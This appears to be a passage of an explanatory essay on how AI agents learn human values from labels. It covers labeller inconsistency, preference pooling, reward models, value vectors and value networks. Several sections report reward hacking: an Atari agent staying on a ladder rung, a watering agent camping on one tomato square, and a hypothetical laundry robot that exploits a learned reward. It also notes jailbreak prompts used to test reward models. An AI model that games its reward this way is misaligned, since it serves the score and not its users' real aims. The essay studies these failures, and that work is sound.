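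If inconsistent labels were just random noise, removing the least consistent labellers should barely change the averages. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two data sets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency was systematic. The remaining labels may still not be closer to anyone's values, since consistent labellers may differ from the others in their views as well as in how carefully they label.

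Language models now often stand in for human teachers, and they have systematic errors of their own. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, asked three models to compare pairs of chatbot responses and then swapped the order. The models reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the pairs. In another test, Jha changed only one model's required answer format. Across 500 comparisons, 146 verdicts moved from the first response to the second and 3 moved the other way, which is too lopsided to be random error.

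### Why behaviour doesn't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a teacher's behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both her values and her systematic errors. They describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents her values, and the planner $p$, which contains all her good sense and biases, turns values into a policy. The machine is given her full policy $\pi$, which specifies what she would do in every situation, and must split it into the right $p$ and $R$. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

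Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$. Every possible set of values is therefore compatible with everything the teacher does. Whatever an agent does based on this evidence, some compatible reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

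Results like this usually disappear once the learner favours simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the pair. They then give three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

- $(p_\pi, 0)$: she values nothing, and her planner outputs $\pi$ regardless.
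- $(p_g, R_\pi)$: she values doing exactly what she does. $R_\pi$ gives 1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the "greedy" planner $p_g$ picks whatever pays most at once. On this account she never makes a mistake.
- $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$: she hates everything she does, and always picks the worst action by her own standards.

In any compatible pair, applying $p$ to $R$ gives $\pi$, so the pair cannot be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of $\pi$ and a few extra instructions, so each is close to the simplest possible. A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify her biases. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to include details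 like these and specify that they are errors rather than tastes.

Armstrong and Mindermann call that last step a conjecture, and their case for it is mostly qualitative, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If $(p, R)$ is the true account of a person, then $(-p, -R)$, in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans backwards, predicts the same behaviour. In a programming language that can express such basic operations briefly, the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the true account, even if it is measured by the program's running time as well as its length.

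The same thing can happen between two people playing poker. Alice has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the two cards. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. Seeing how she reached the decision might reveal which goal she has, but only to an observer who already knew what the steps in her thinking meant.

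### Four labels from two teachers

Giving a label is also a kind of behaviour, so the theorem carries over, with a labelling rule in place of the planner. Suppose an agent has four labelled outcomes:

| Outcome | Label | Value to a sincere teacher | Value to a perverse teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed made | good | +1 | −1 |
| Laundry folded | good | +1 | −1 |
| Lamp broken | bad | −1 | +1 |
| Kitchen flooded | bad | −1 | +1 |

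The sincere teacher has values $R$ and calls an outcome good when its value to her is positive. The perverse teacher has values $-R$ and calls an outcome good when its value to her is negative. Their labels agree on all four outcomes and would agree on any others, but the agent should make beds if the teacher is sincere and flood the kitchen if she is perverse. A teacher who values nothing and reads the labels off a card would also fit. A teacher could be for or against each of the four outcomes in 16 combinations, and each combination fits these labels under some labelling rule.

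Assuming that the teacher is sincere avoids the result, because it leaves only one of the 16 patterns. Most training on labels depends on this assumption. Ruling out perverse teachers is a minor restriction, since they are surely rare.

Assuming that every label is sincere and correct leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose the photograph of the flood shows only the dry half of the kitchen, and the teacher labels it good. The agent must then conclude that she likes this flood. This is much like the second absurd pair, in which a person's values repeat her behaviour. The engineer could relax the assumption and allow that one label in the four may be wrong. Then five patterns fit, the one that matches every label and four that each reverse one of them. The engineer can't tell from the labels which pattern is right, and has to add an assumption about where this teacher goes wrong, for example that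 she misjudges whatever lies outside the picture.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions normative assumptions, and they are fairly hopeful about finding good ones. People constantly judge what others want and when they have made mistakes, and these judgements often agree, so people must already share some assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a general assumption called resource rationality, which holds that many apparent biases come from sensible use of limited time and thought, and they think it may avoid the problem that simplicity could not. A learner that assumed this would give more weight to decisions a person had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and thought it extremely hard to carry out. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

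A modest version seems workable for labels. The teacher could label some outcomes twice, once at a glance and once after looking carefully from several angles, and the engineer could treat the second label as closer to her values. Language models may help too, because they are trained on human writing, which is full of people explaining one another's wants and mistakes. In both cases someone still has to decide which judgements to trust, using something other than the labels.

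### Values that hold still

Even careful labels go out of date. One person who had rated AI-generated images for *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) rated some of them again six months later. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most of the changes were by one grade. After looking at examples, the researchers concluded that the rater had become more critical and more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people or things, not that the images were ambiguous.

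It is hard to tell whether this rater's values had changed or the rater had got better at applying them. If the rater had improved, engineers should discard the old labels. If the rater's values had changed, the old labels were right when the rater gave them. A classifier trained on both the old and new labels learns an average of the two, which fits neither case.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of change is normal. People have preferences at several levels, from passing wishes to lifelong commitments, and form some of them while interacting with the AI system. Labels collected at one time may therefore record a passing wish and miss a commitment. An agent that keeps acting on old labels could also hold people to values they have outgrown. Retraining on new labels avoids this, but may give the agent a reason to influence what the teacher comes to want.

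### Pooling several teachers

Engineers usually merge labels from many people and train one value model on them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as who gave the label or what instructions that person was following.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on merged comparisons provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of winning a comparison against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common.

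For example, five members of a family label comparisons between three places for toys. Three of them prefer the shelf to the box and the box to the space under the bed. The other two prefer the box to under the bed and under the bed to the shelf. The merged labels look like this:

| | Against shelf | Against box | Against under the bed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
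| Box | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Under the bed | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The trained model ranks the box first, the shelf second and under the bed last. Nobody in the family has that ranking, and it contradicts the direct comparison of shelf and box. In that comparison, 60% of the labels favour the shelf, but the best-fitting scores give the shelf only a 42% chance of beating the box.

The box may be a decent compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the family never agreed to vote this way, and the result depends on which options they happened to label. Without the comparisons involving the space under the bed, the shelf would win. People can also gain from labelling insincerely under Borda count. If the three who favour the shelf pretended to prefer the space under the bed to the box, the box's average would fall to 40% and the shelf would come first.

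Merged comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose 20% of its users come from low-income families and gain 10 from hearing about a grant they qualify for, while the other 80% lose 1 from the distraction. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 on average, but it is the worse option in 80% of the labels. If the low-income students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4 and the labels would be the same. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases using such comparisons, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons with hidden context. The merged ranking generally does match the ranking by average value when the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every option. Grades could record how much people care, but only if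 everyone used the scale the same way, and the experts grading aesthetics did not.

The same problem arises when a single company merges labels given under two sets of instructions. In a public data set from Anthropic, some labellers chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness model 3.7%, and the merged model 25.1%.

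Their remedy was a model that outputs a range of scores for each response instead of one. A wide range suggests that the labels depended on something hidden. When they judged each response by the low end of its range, the better version preferred harmful answers only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless questions was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary merged model. This caution is useful for avoiding harmful answers, but it could also give a low score to a response that a minority badly needs and everyone else mildly dislikes. Engineers could instead train separate models for different groups, if they know who belongs to which group.

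Individual labels depend a good deal on who does the labelling. Jha used a data set in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each pair of chatbot responses. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha then kept only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. These were probably the easier pairs, so the groups may name opposite winners more often across the full data set.

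These differences nearly disappeared in the overall results, where the six chatbots in the data set ranked in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used. Jha attributes this partly to luck and to the small number of chatbots, and calculates that with ten chatbots, switching groups would change the order 86% of the time. A reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the model's training labels are sound.

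Labellers sometimes disagree because they interpret a word differently, not because their values differ. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Asking each of them again later won't reveal this, because each may answer consistently. Clearer instructions would help, but a separate value model for each person would treat differences in interpretation as differences in values.

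How to treat the remaining disagreements depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three models, in which labels extend the designers' judgement, serve as evidence, or carry the labellers' own authority. If a company only wants its own policy applied, a labeller who departs from it has made a mistake. If the labellers have authority over the result, the same departure counts as a vote, and the company needs a voting rule it can defend. Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and choosing the right model for each.

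### Whether preferences are the right target

Even if all five assumptions held, labels might reveal only what the teacher prefers, and some researchers doubt that this is what an agent should learn. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, objects that the standard concept of a preference treats a person as a black box that turns situations into choices. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, children point at one of two trays and get the treats on the other. Many three-year-olds understand this rule but still point at the tray with five treats, so they get only two. A learner that treated their choices as preferences would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

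Sotala's other main objection concerns new situations. American law once held that a landowner owned all the air above the land. Under that rule, every long flight would have been a series of trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. The change seems sensible because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A learner that knew only that people had favoured unlimited ownership, and not why, could not have worked out that the change was sensible.

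Sotala proposes that human values are concepts to which the brain has attached good or bad feelings, because they pick out situations that led to rewards in the past. A value learner would map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to judge new outcomes. But Sotala concedes that the theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

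Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a wider set of ideas, which they call preferentist. These include the claims that human choices roughly maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty, which have much more content than a judgement that one option is better than another. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then makes a decision, which is the only step that an outcome label records.

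They would still let engineers learn a reward function for a narrow task, presumably including inserting a memory stick into its socket, if people are willing to compare all the outcomes on a single scale. For a general-purpose assistant, they would replace the user's preferences with standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have agreed on.

This still requires a teacher, but it changes the question she answers. She might now label whether a response meets the agreed standard instead of whether she likes it, which could reduce disagreements that come from personal taste. But she could still see only part of what happened, make systematic mistakes, or read the standard differently from her colleagues.

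Preference-based methods also have defenders. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) draws on a debate in political philosophy to argue that reformers don't need a picture of the perfectly just society, because they can compare the available options, reduce obvious harms and revise as they go. Pattison thinks RLHF works in much the same way, so its lack of fixed principles is a strength when people disagree about ideals. In the 2026 version, Pattison adds that such methods have produced measurable improvements by targeting "manifest harms".

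This is a good reply to the charge that RLHF has no moral basis, and it fits a chatbot whose makers can correct it every few months. It is weaker for harms that aren't evident, because the operator has no reason to revise anything if she believes that her friend is safe.

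## What form the learned values take

The classifiers and reward models described so far turn each outcome into one number. Researchers have proposed two richer forms. One is a list with a score for each named value, and the other is a network in which beliefs about cause and effect link some values to others. An agent can learn only what the chosen form can store, however many labelled outcomes it is given.

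### A single score

A model that gives each outcome a single score can rank any set of outcomes, and if the size of the gaps between scores is meaningful, it can also weigh a risk against a benefit. But it can't store the reason for a rating. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. The model can rate both "vaccinated" and "free of flu" highly, but it can't record that she wants the vaccination in order to avoid flu. If the strain the vaccine protects against died out, she would have no reason to get vaccinated, but the learned score for "vaccinated" would stay high until someone relabelled that outcome.

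Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do. They distinguish a state's reward $r$, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value $V$, which also counts the rewards expected to follow. People usually choose by $V$. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables and be thinking of her health. A reward model trained on her choices can end up with a mixture of the two, which, apart from a change of scale, is

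$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $\beta$ is the degree of mixing.

For example, suppose a robot waits about 100 minutes for a load of dirty laundry to build up. It then spends one minute loading the washing machine, a nuisance with a reward of −1, and a minute later there is clean laundry, with a reward of 100. Repeating this cycle earns 99 every 102 minutes, or about 0.97 a minute. Now suppose the learned reward for loading is +5, because the teacher knows that clean laundry will follow. Under the learned reward, doing the laundry properly earns about 1.03 a minute, but fiddling with the load forever earns 5 a minute. The robot therefore fiddles with the load, which earns −1 a minute under the true reward, the worst possible result.

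Marklund and colleagues prove that in a three-state problem with this structure, even slight mixing leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. They also prove that if a teacher compares single steps and takes into account where each one leads, the standard method for learning from comparisons recovers $V$ instead of $r$, even with unlimited comparisons.

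They leave a more general theorem to future work, but similar failures have occurred in simulations. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In one game, the agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports an agent that should have watered every tomato plant on a grid. The agent received the learned reward for being on any square with a tomato, so it stayed on one.

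All these agents add up rewards over time. An agent that uses its score only once, to choose between complete outcomes, can't collect the same reward repeatedly. If that agent's score also counts what usually follows, this does little harm as long as the same things still follow.

### A score for each named value

A vector of scores separates what an outcome is like from how much someone cares. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability. A "grounding" gives each value a meaning by scoring how well any outcome serves it. A person's "value system" is their overall ranking of outcomes, which the model represents by weighting those scores:

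$$A_j(o) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\,A_i(o)$$

Here $A_i(o)$ is outcome $o$'s score on value $i$, which is the same for everyone, and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight person $j$ gives that value.

In their example, a driver chooses between a short trip through a congested city and a slightly longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, so takes the motorway. A driver who gives efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability prefers the city. The same scores can therefore explain both drivers' choices, which differ because the drivers weight the scores differently.

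This requires two kinds of label. The system learns the grounding from answers to questions like "Which route is more sustainable?" and the weights from answers to "Which route do you prefer?" In the paper on individual people, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ask experts the first kind of question about each value, and infer the weights from a person's behaviour instead of asking for preferences. The experts also have to say how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking alone wouldn't show whether a large gain in sustainability makes up for a small loss of efficiency.

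The experiments tested the method on simulated people in two environments. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, against proximity, meaning saving lives above all else. The algorithm recovered the weights of these two values almost exactly. In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network, guided by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies produced essentially the same routes as the drivers took, but some of the learned weights were wrong. For example, the algorithm learned weights of 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45 for a driver whose true weights were 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

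This happened because fast roads also tended to save fuel, so a preference for speed looked like a preference for sustainability. The error does no harm until a route breaks that pattern. Suppose a new route improves the sustainability score by 1 and worsens the efficiency score by 0.2. The real driver would rate the change at −0.13, but an agent using the learned weights would rate it at +0.06 and choose a route the driver doesn't want. The test also made learning easier by giving the algorithm each simulated person's exact policy instead of a sample of their trips.

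### Sorting people into groups

Learning separate weights for each person takes a lot of data, and using one set for a whole society hides differences between people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that looks for a few groups whose members share weights. Each person compares pairs of outcomes, labelling which is better on each value and which they prefer overall. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their preferences, adjusts the weights and the shared grounding to fit the labels, and repeats both steps. Meanwhile, it trains a policy for each group and asks people about the behaviour those policies produce.

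Three measures describe the result, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Coherence is the share of people's labels on the individual values that the shared grounding gets right.
- Representativeness is the share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights get right.
- Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. If it is near 0, at least one group is redundant.

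The algorithm puts coherence first, then looks for groups that combine high representativeness with high conciseness.

The researchers built one society of 15 simulated firefighters with five sets of weights, and another of 28 simulated drivers with 14 sets. The drivers valued reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The researchers compared the new algorithm, SVSL-P, with two others. SVSL, their own earlier method, learns from a fixed set of labels without collecting more. PbMORL, an existing method, learns a vector of rewards but doesn't group people, so the researchers assigned people to evenly spaced sets of weights afterwards. The last column below gives the largest loss, across all weightings of the values, from using the learned groups' policies instead of reference policies trained on the true scores.

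| Society | Method | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0.915 | 0.859 | 0.163 | 46.65 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.892 | 0.067 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.049 | 0.17 |
| Drivers | SVSL | 0.771 | 0.695 | 0.051 | 18.56 |
| Drivers | PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.761 | 0.031 | 1.78 |
| Drivers | SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.839 | 0.044 | 1.52 |

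For the firefighters, SVSL's value model predicted 91.5% of preferences correctly, but the policies trained on it were useless. Its training comparisons didn't adequately cover the situations those policies got into, and SVSL had no way to request comparisons that did. High accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a value model is safe to act on.

The groups are less convincing. SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups of drivers, although the researchers had built in 14 sets of weights. The two most similar groups of drivers disagreed on only 4.4% of comparisons, while the model got 9.2% of individual preferences wrong, so the boundary between those groups could easily be an artefact of the model's errors.

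### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, which have shared principles, but they accept that it may fail in a multicultural society. They also note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal division of work to another.

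Suppose two housemates care equally about fairness and quiet. One thinks a fair rota gives everyone the same hours of cleaning, and the other thinks whoever makes the mess should clean it up. Whenever these ideas favour different plans, the housemates' fairness labels cancel out, and the two plans get about the same shared fairness score. The algorithm can then attribute their opposite choices only to mistakes or to different weights, although their weights are the same.

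The engineers could at least notice the disagreement between the two housemates, because the shared grounding can match only one of them on each disputed plan, which lowers coherence. If the engineers had pooled the housemates' overall preferences into one score, the disagreement would have been part of the hidden context.

The simulations can't test the assumption, because every simulated person's labels came from the same true scores. The earlier *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) doesn't test it either, though it used real choices. In its data, 388 people in Switzerland each chose between two train routes nine times. A single set of weights predicted 80.7% of the choices, and separate weights for three groups predicted 84.5%. The groups cared mostly about comfort (about 262 people), time (88) and cost (38). Business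 travellers were unusually common in the time group, which is encouraging because the algorithm had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip.

But the researchers, not the travellers, decided which routes to label more comfortable. They gave that label to a route if it had fewer changes and a shorter gap between trains. The grounding's perfect coherence therefore shows only that the network learned the researchers' definitions. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on just one of the two features, they left the comfort label open. They suggest that this freedom may be why the model with a single set of weights relied entirely on comfort. What the model learned as "comfort" may therefore include whatever helped to predict the choices in those cases, which makes the large comfort group hard to interpret.

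A weighted sum of scores also can't represent some ordinary preferences. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. With any weights that sum to 1, at least one of the lopsided plans gets 5 or more and the balanced plan gets 4, so the sum can't represent a person who prefers the balanced plan. It can represent a driver who usually favours speed but puts sustainability first in crowded areas only if the weights change with the context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list context-dependent weights as future work.

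They also call their list of values "flat" because it doesn't record that one value serves another. In their firefighter simulation, preparing the equipment earns 0.5 for professionalism, although equipment is presumably a means of fighting fires. The simulation deducts 1 for preparing equipment that is already prepared, which stops the agent from collecting the reward repeatedly like the robot with the washing machine, but in a home someone would have to think of every such rule.

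### A network of values

de Font-Reaulx proposes storing the reasons. In this model, each outcome has an intrinsic value $r(o)$, which is often zero, and gains or loses further value through the outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that it affects:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact is the expected value of what happens to $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't:

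$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) ={}& \big[V(x)P(x\mid o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big]\\ &-\big[V(x)P(x\mid\neg o)+V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid\neg o)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\neg x$ means that $x$ doesn't happen, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

Suppose Miriam values flu at −100 and its absence at 0, and believes vaccination cuts her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. The first bracket is −100 × 0.1 = −10 and the second is −100 × 0.4 = −40. Vaccination is therefore worth −10 − (−40) = +30. If she dislikes needles and gives the injection an intrinsic value of −2, the total is 28. For someone who is already immune, both brackets are 0 and vaccination is worth nothing.

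The probabilities have to describe what vaccination would cause. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more often, and a model that only compared their flu rates with other people's would count the effect of handwashing as an effect of the vaccine. For this reason, de Font-Reaulx says that a full version should replace the ordinary conditional probabilities with ones that describe causal effects.

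The simple formula also gives wrong values on longer chains. Suppose flu is worth −60 in itself and always makes Miriam miss a week's work, which is worth −40 and would not otherwise happen. Flu then totals −100, as before. But the formula also gives *not* having flu a value of +40, because Miriam avoids missing the week's work. The difference between the two becomes 140, so vaccination gets a value of 42 instead of 30. Setting the value of every outcome's absence to 0 corrects this.

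### Outcomes nobody has labelled

de Font-Reaulx developed this model to solve what he calls the value generalisation problem: people care about far more outcomes than they will ever have a chance to show. He has never met the cousin of Emmanuel Macron, the French president, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. The cousin presumably values health, and scorpions threaten it. A music service can guess which songs someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners, but nobody has a record of reactions to an unprecedented catastrophe. An agent with a network could still work out that people would hate one, because it would destroy things they are known to value.

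A network that combines beliefs with values works well for outcomes that matter because of their effects. Suppose a household robot's plan would tidy the kitchen but leave a gas tap slightly open. A classifier trained on photographs would rate the room highly, since the gas is invisible. A network that includes the belief that gas can poison people, and assigns poisoning a very low value, would reject the plan even though the owner had never labelled a gas leak.

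A causal diagram doesn't help with outcomes whose intrinsic value is in doubt. An agent could know everything that Soares's tiny smiling figures would cause and still not know what value of $r$ to give them. A drug that left everyone healthy, contented and passive raises the same difficulty. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on how much people value contentment and how much they value running their own lives, which the diagram doesn't show.

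The network therefore reduces the problem of valuing new outcomes to the problem of learning basic values. This helps if the basic values are few and easy to learn. de Font-Reaulx cites extensive evidence from neuroscience that brains compute expected value in a common currency, which supports the idea that people value many things as means. It doesn't show that they value only a few things as ends. People can predict a stranger's feelings about scorpions partly because they share the stranger's fear of pain, and an agent would have to learn about that fear. The proposal has not been tested in an experiment, so nobody yet knows how well such a network would perform.

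### Finding the basic values

De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume on one way to look for basic values, which is to keep asking why. A man who is asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. He can give no further reason for hating pain, so avoiding it is an end in itself. An agent could question its teacher this way, though people may invent reasons on the spot, just as they construct preferences.

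Inferring the ends from choices alone is harder. If Miriam treats vaccination as worth 30, she may value flu at −100 and think the vaccine cuts her risk by 0.3, or value flu at −300 and think it cuts her risk by 0.1. She would sacrifice more for a certain cure in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to learn her beliefs as well as her choices.

Based on the formula, a better kind of label might be the teacher's rating of an outcome in a hypothetical case where its usual effects don't follow. If Miriam still wanted the vaccination after learning that she was immune, the agent should look for another reason, such as protecting her family, or give vaccination some intrinsic value. If she lost interest, the agent would have good evidence that she valued it only as a means. This would take more labelling and would work only for effects that someone has thought to remove.

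### When the teacher's beliefs are false

A network can also separate a teacher's values from her mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx imagines a person who smokes only because they wrongly believe it has negligible effects on their health. Suppose they value the enjoyment of smoking at +10 and serious illness at −100, and think smoking adds 0.01 to their risk of serious illness. Smoking is then worth 10 − 1 = +9 to them. If it really adds 0.2, the same values give 10 − 20 = −10. A model with a single score would learn the +9.

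He leaves open which number the agent should act on. If it uses the person's beliefs, it will buy cigarettes that the person would refuse if better informed. Using its own beliefs means overruling the person whenever they disagree about the facts, even when the agent is wrong. An agent that can show the person both calculations doesn't have to choose between them silently. This ability to show both seems to be the most useful thing about the network, and it doesn't require a complete list of basic values.

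All three forms require someone to have already divided the possibilities into outcomes. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that for agents with limited powers of thought, this division itself encodes values. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes she must keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself which of the two to have. If she asked instead whether to have something spicy, she might eat something else. Her explicit values could be the same in both cases, so a model that stored only her scores would not capture the difference.

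## How the agent's concepts shape what it generalises

The way an agent divides up the possibilities also determines which other outcomes each label affects. Suppose the owner of the household robot labels a photograph of clothes on the floor as bad. If the robot's concepts place this photograph close to other pictures of fabric on a floor, the robot will lower its ratings of rooms with rugs and will roll up the rugs. If they place it close to pictures of plates on the sofa and books in the bath, the robot will instead lower its ratings of rooms where things are out of place. The robot can fit the label perfectly with either set of concepts.

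A classifier extends a label to whatever it represents as similar, so the same labels teach different values to agents that group things differently. Researchers can measure how similarly a person and a machine represent things, called representational alignment, by having both rate the similarity of many pairs of things and correlating their ratings. A rank correlation is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order, from least to most similar, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

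### Should the robot recycle the letter?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out how a mismatch in similarity judgements becomes a mismatch in values. A small example shows the mechanism. The owner has labelled two actions: recycling an old newspaper is good (+1) and recycling her child's drawing is bad (−1). The robot must now rate a new action, recycling a handwritten letter. To the owner, a letter is a keepsake, like the drawing. To the robot, it is a sheet of text, like the newspaper. In these similarity matrices, the rows and columns stand for the newspaper, the drawing and the letter, in that order:

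$$S_{\text{owner}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0.3\\0.2&1&0.8\\0.3&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad S_{\text{robot}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2&0.8\\0.2&1&0.3\\0.8&0.3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Wynn and colleagues' theory uses Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method that gives similar cases similar values. It predicts the value of a new case as

$$\hat y = k_*^{\top}K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the labels, $K$ holds the similarities among the labelled cases, and $k_*$ holds the similarities between the new case and each labelled one. The inverse of $K$ keeps near-duplicates from counting twice. With one label of +1 and one of −1, the formula reduces to

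$$\hat y=\frac{s(\text{letter, newspaper})-s(\text{letter, drawing})}{1-s(\text{newspaper, drawing})}$$

Both calculations use the same labels. The owner's similarities give (0.3 − 0.8)/0.8 = −0.625, so recycling the letter is bad. The robot's similarities give (0.8 − 0.3)/0.8 = +0.625, so the robot recycles it. The rank correlation between the two sets of similarities is 0.5, so a robot can moderately agree with its owner about which things are similar and still reach the opposite verdict.

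### How the error grows

Wynn and colleagues define the agent's error as the difference between its prediction and the one it would have made from the same labels using the teacher's similarities. They first estimate how far the agent's similarities typically are from the teacher's. If the two sets have the same average, the same spread $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the typical gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. This is $0.45\sigma$ at a correlation of 0.9 and $1.10\sigma$ at 0.4, so at the lower correlation the typical gap is larger than the normal variation between pairs.

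They then ask how much a wrong similarity changes the prediction. To keep the algebra short, they assume that the new action is equally similar to two labelled ones. If that similarity is $c$ and the two labelled actions have a similarity of $p$ to each other, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\frac{c\,(y_1+y_2)}{1+p}$$

If both labels are +1 and all the similarities are 0.5, the prediction is 0.667. If the agent underestimates $c$ by 0.1, the prediction falls to 0.533, an error of 0.133. If it overestimates $p$ by 0.1, the prediction falls only to 0.625, an error of 0.042. Misjudging how a new case relates to the labelled ones therefore causes about three times as much error as misjudging how the labelled cases relate to each other. Wynn and colleagues reach the same conclusion for larger numbers of cases, also assuming uniform similarities.

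This simplification doesn't cover the letter, where the robot has to decide which of two conflicting labels applies. With labels of +1 and −1, the formula gives 0 whatever the value of $c$. The full calculation still supports the paper's conclusion in this example, because only a mistake about the letter's own similarities can change whether the robot rates it good or bad. If the robot judges the letter as the owner does but rates the newspaper and the drawing as 0.5 similar instead of 0.2, it gives the letter −1.00, which is too low but still negative. If it is off by the same 0.3 on each of the letter's similarities, rating them 0.6 and 0.5, it gives the letter +0.125 and recycles it.

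The theory also takes the teacher's similarity judgements as the standard, but they may be a poor guide to her values. The owner might see two letters as almost identical yet want to keep only the one from her grandmother.

### Fifty actions and ten values

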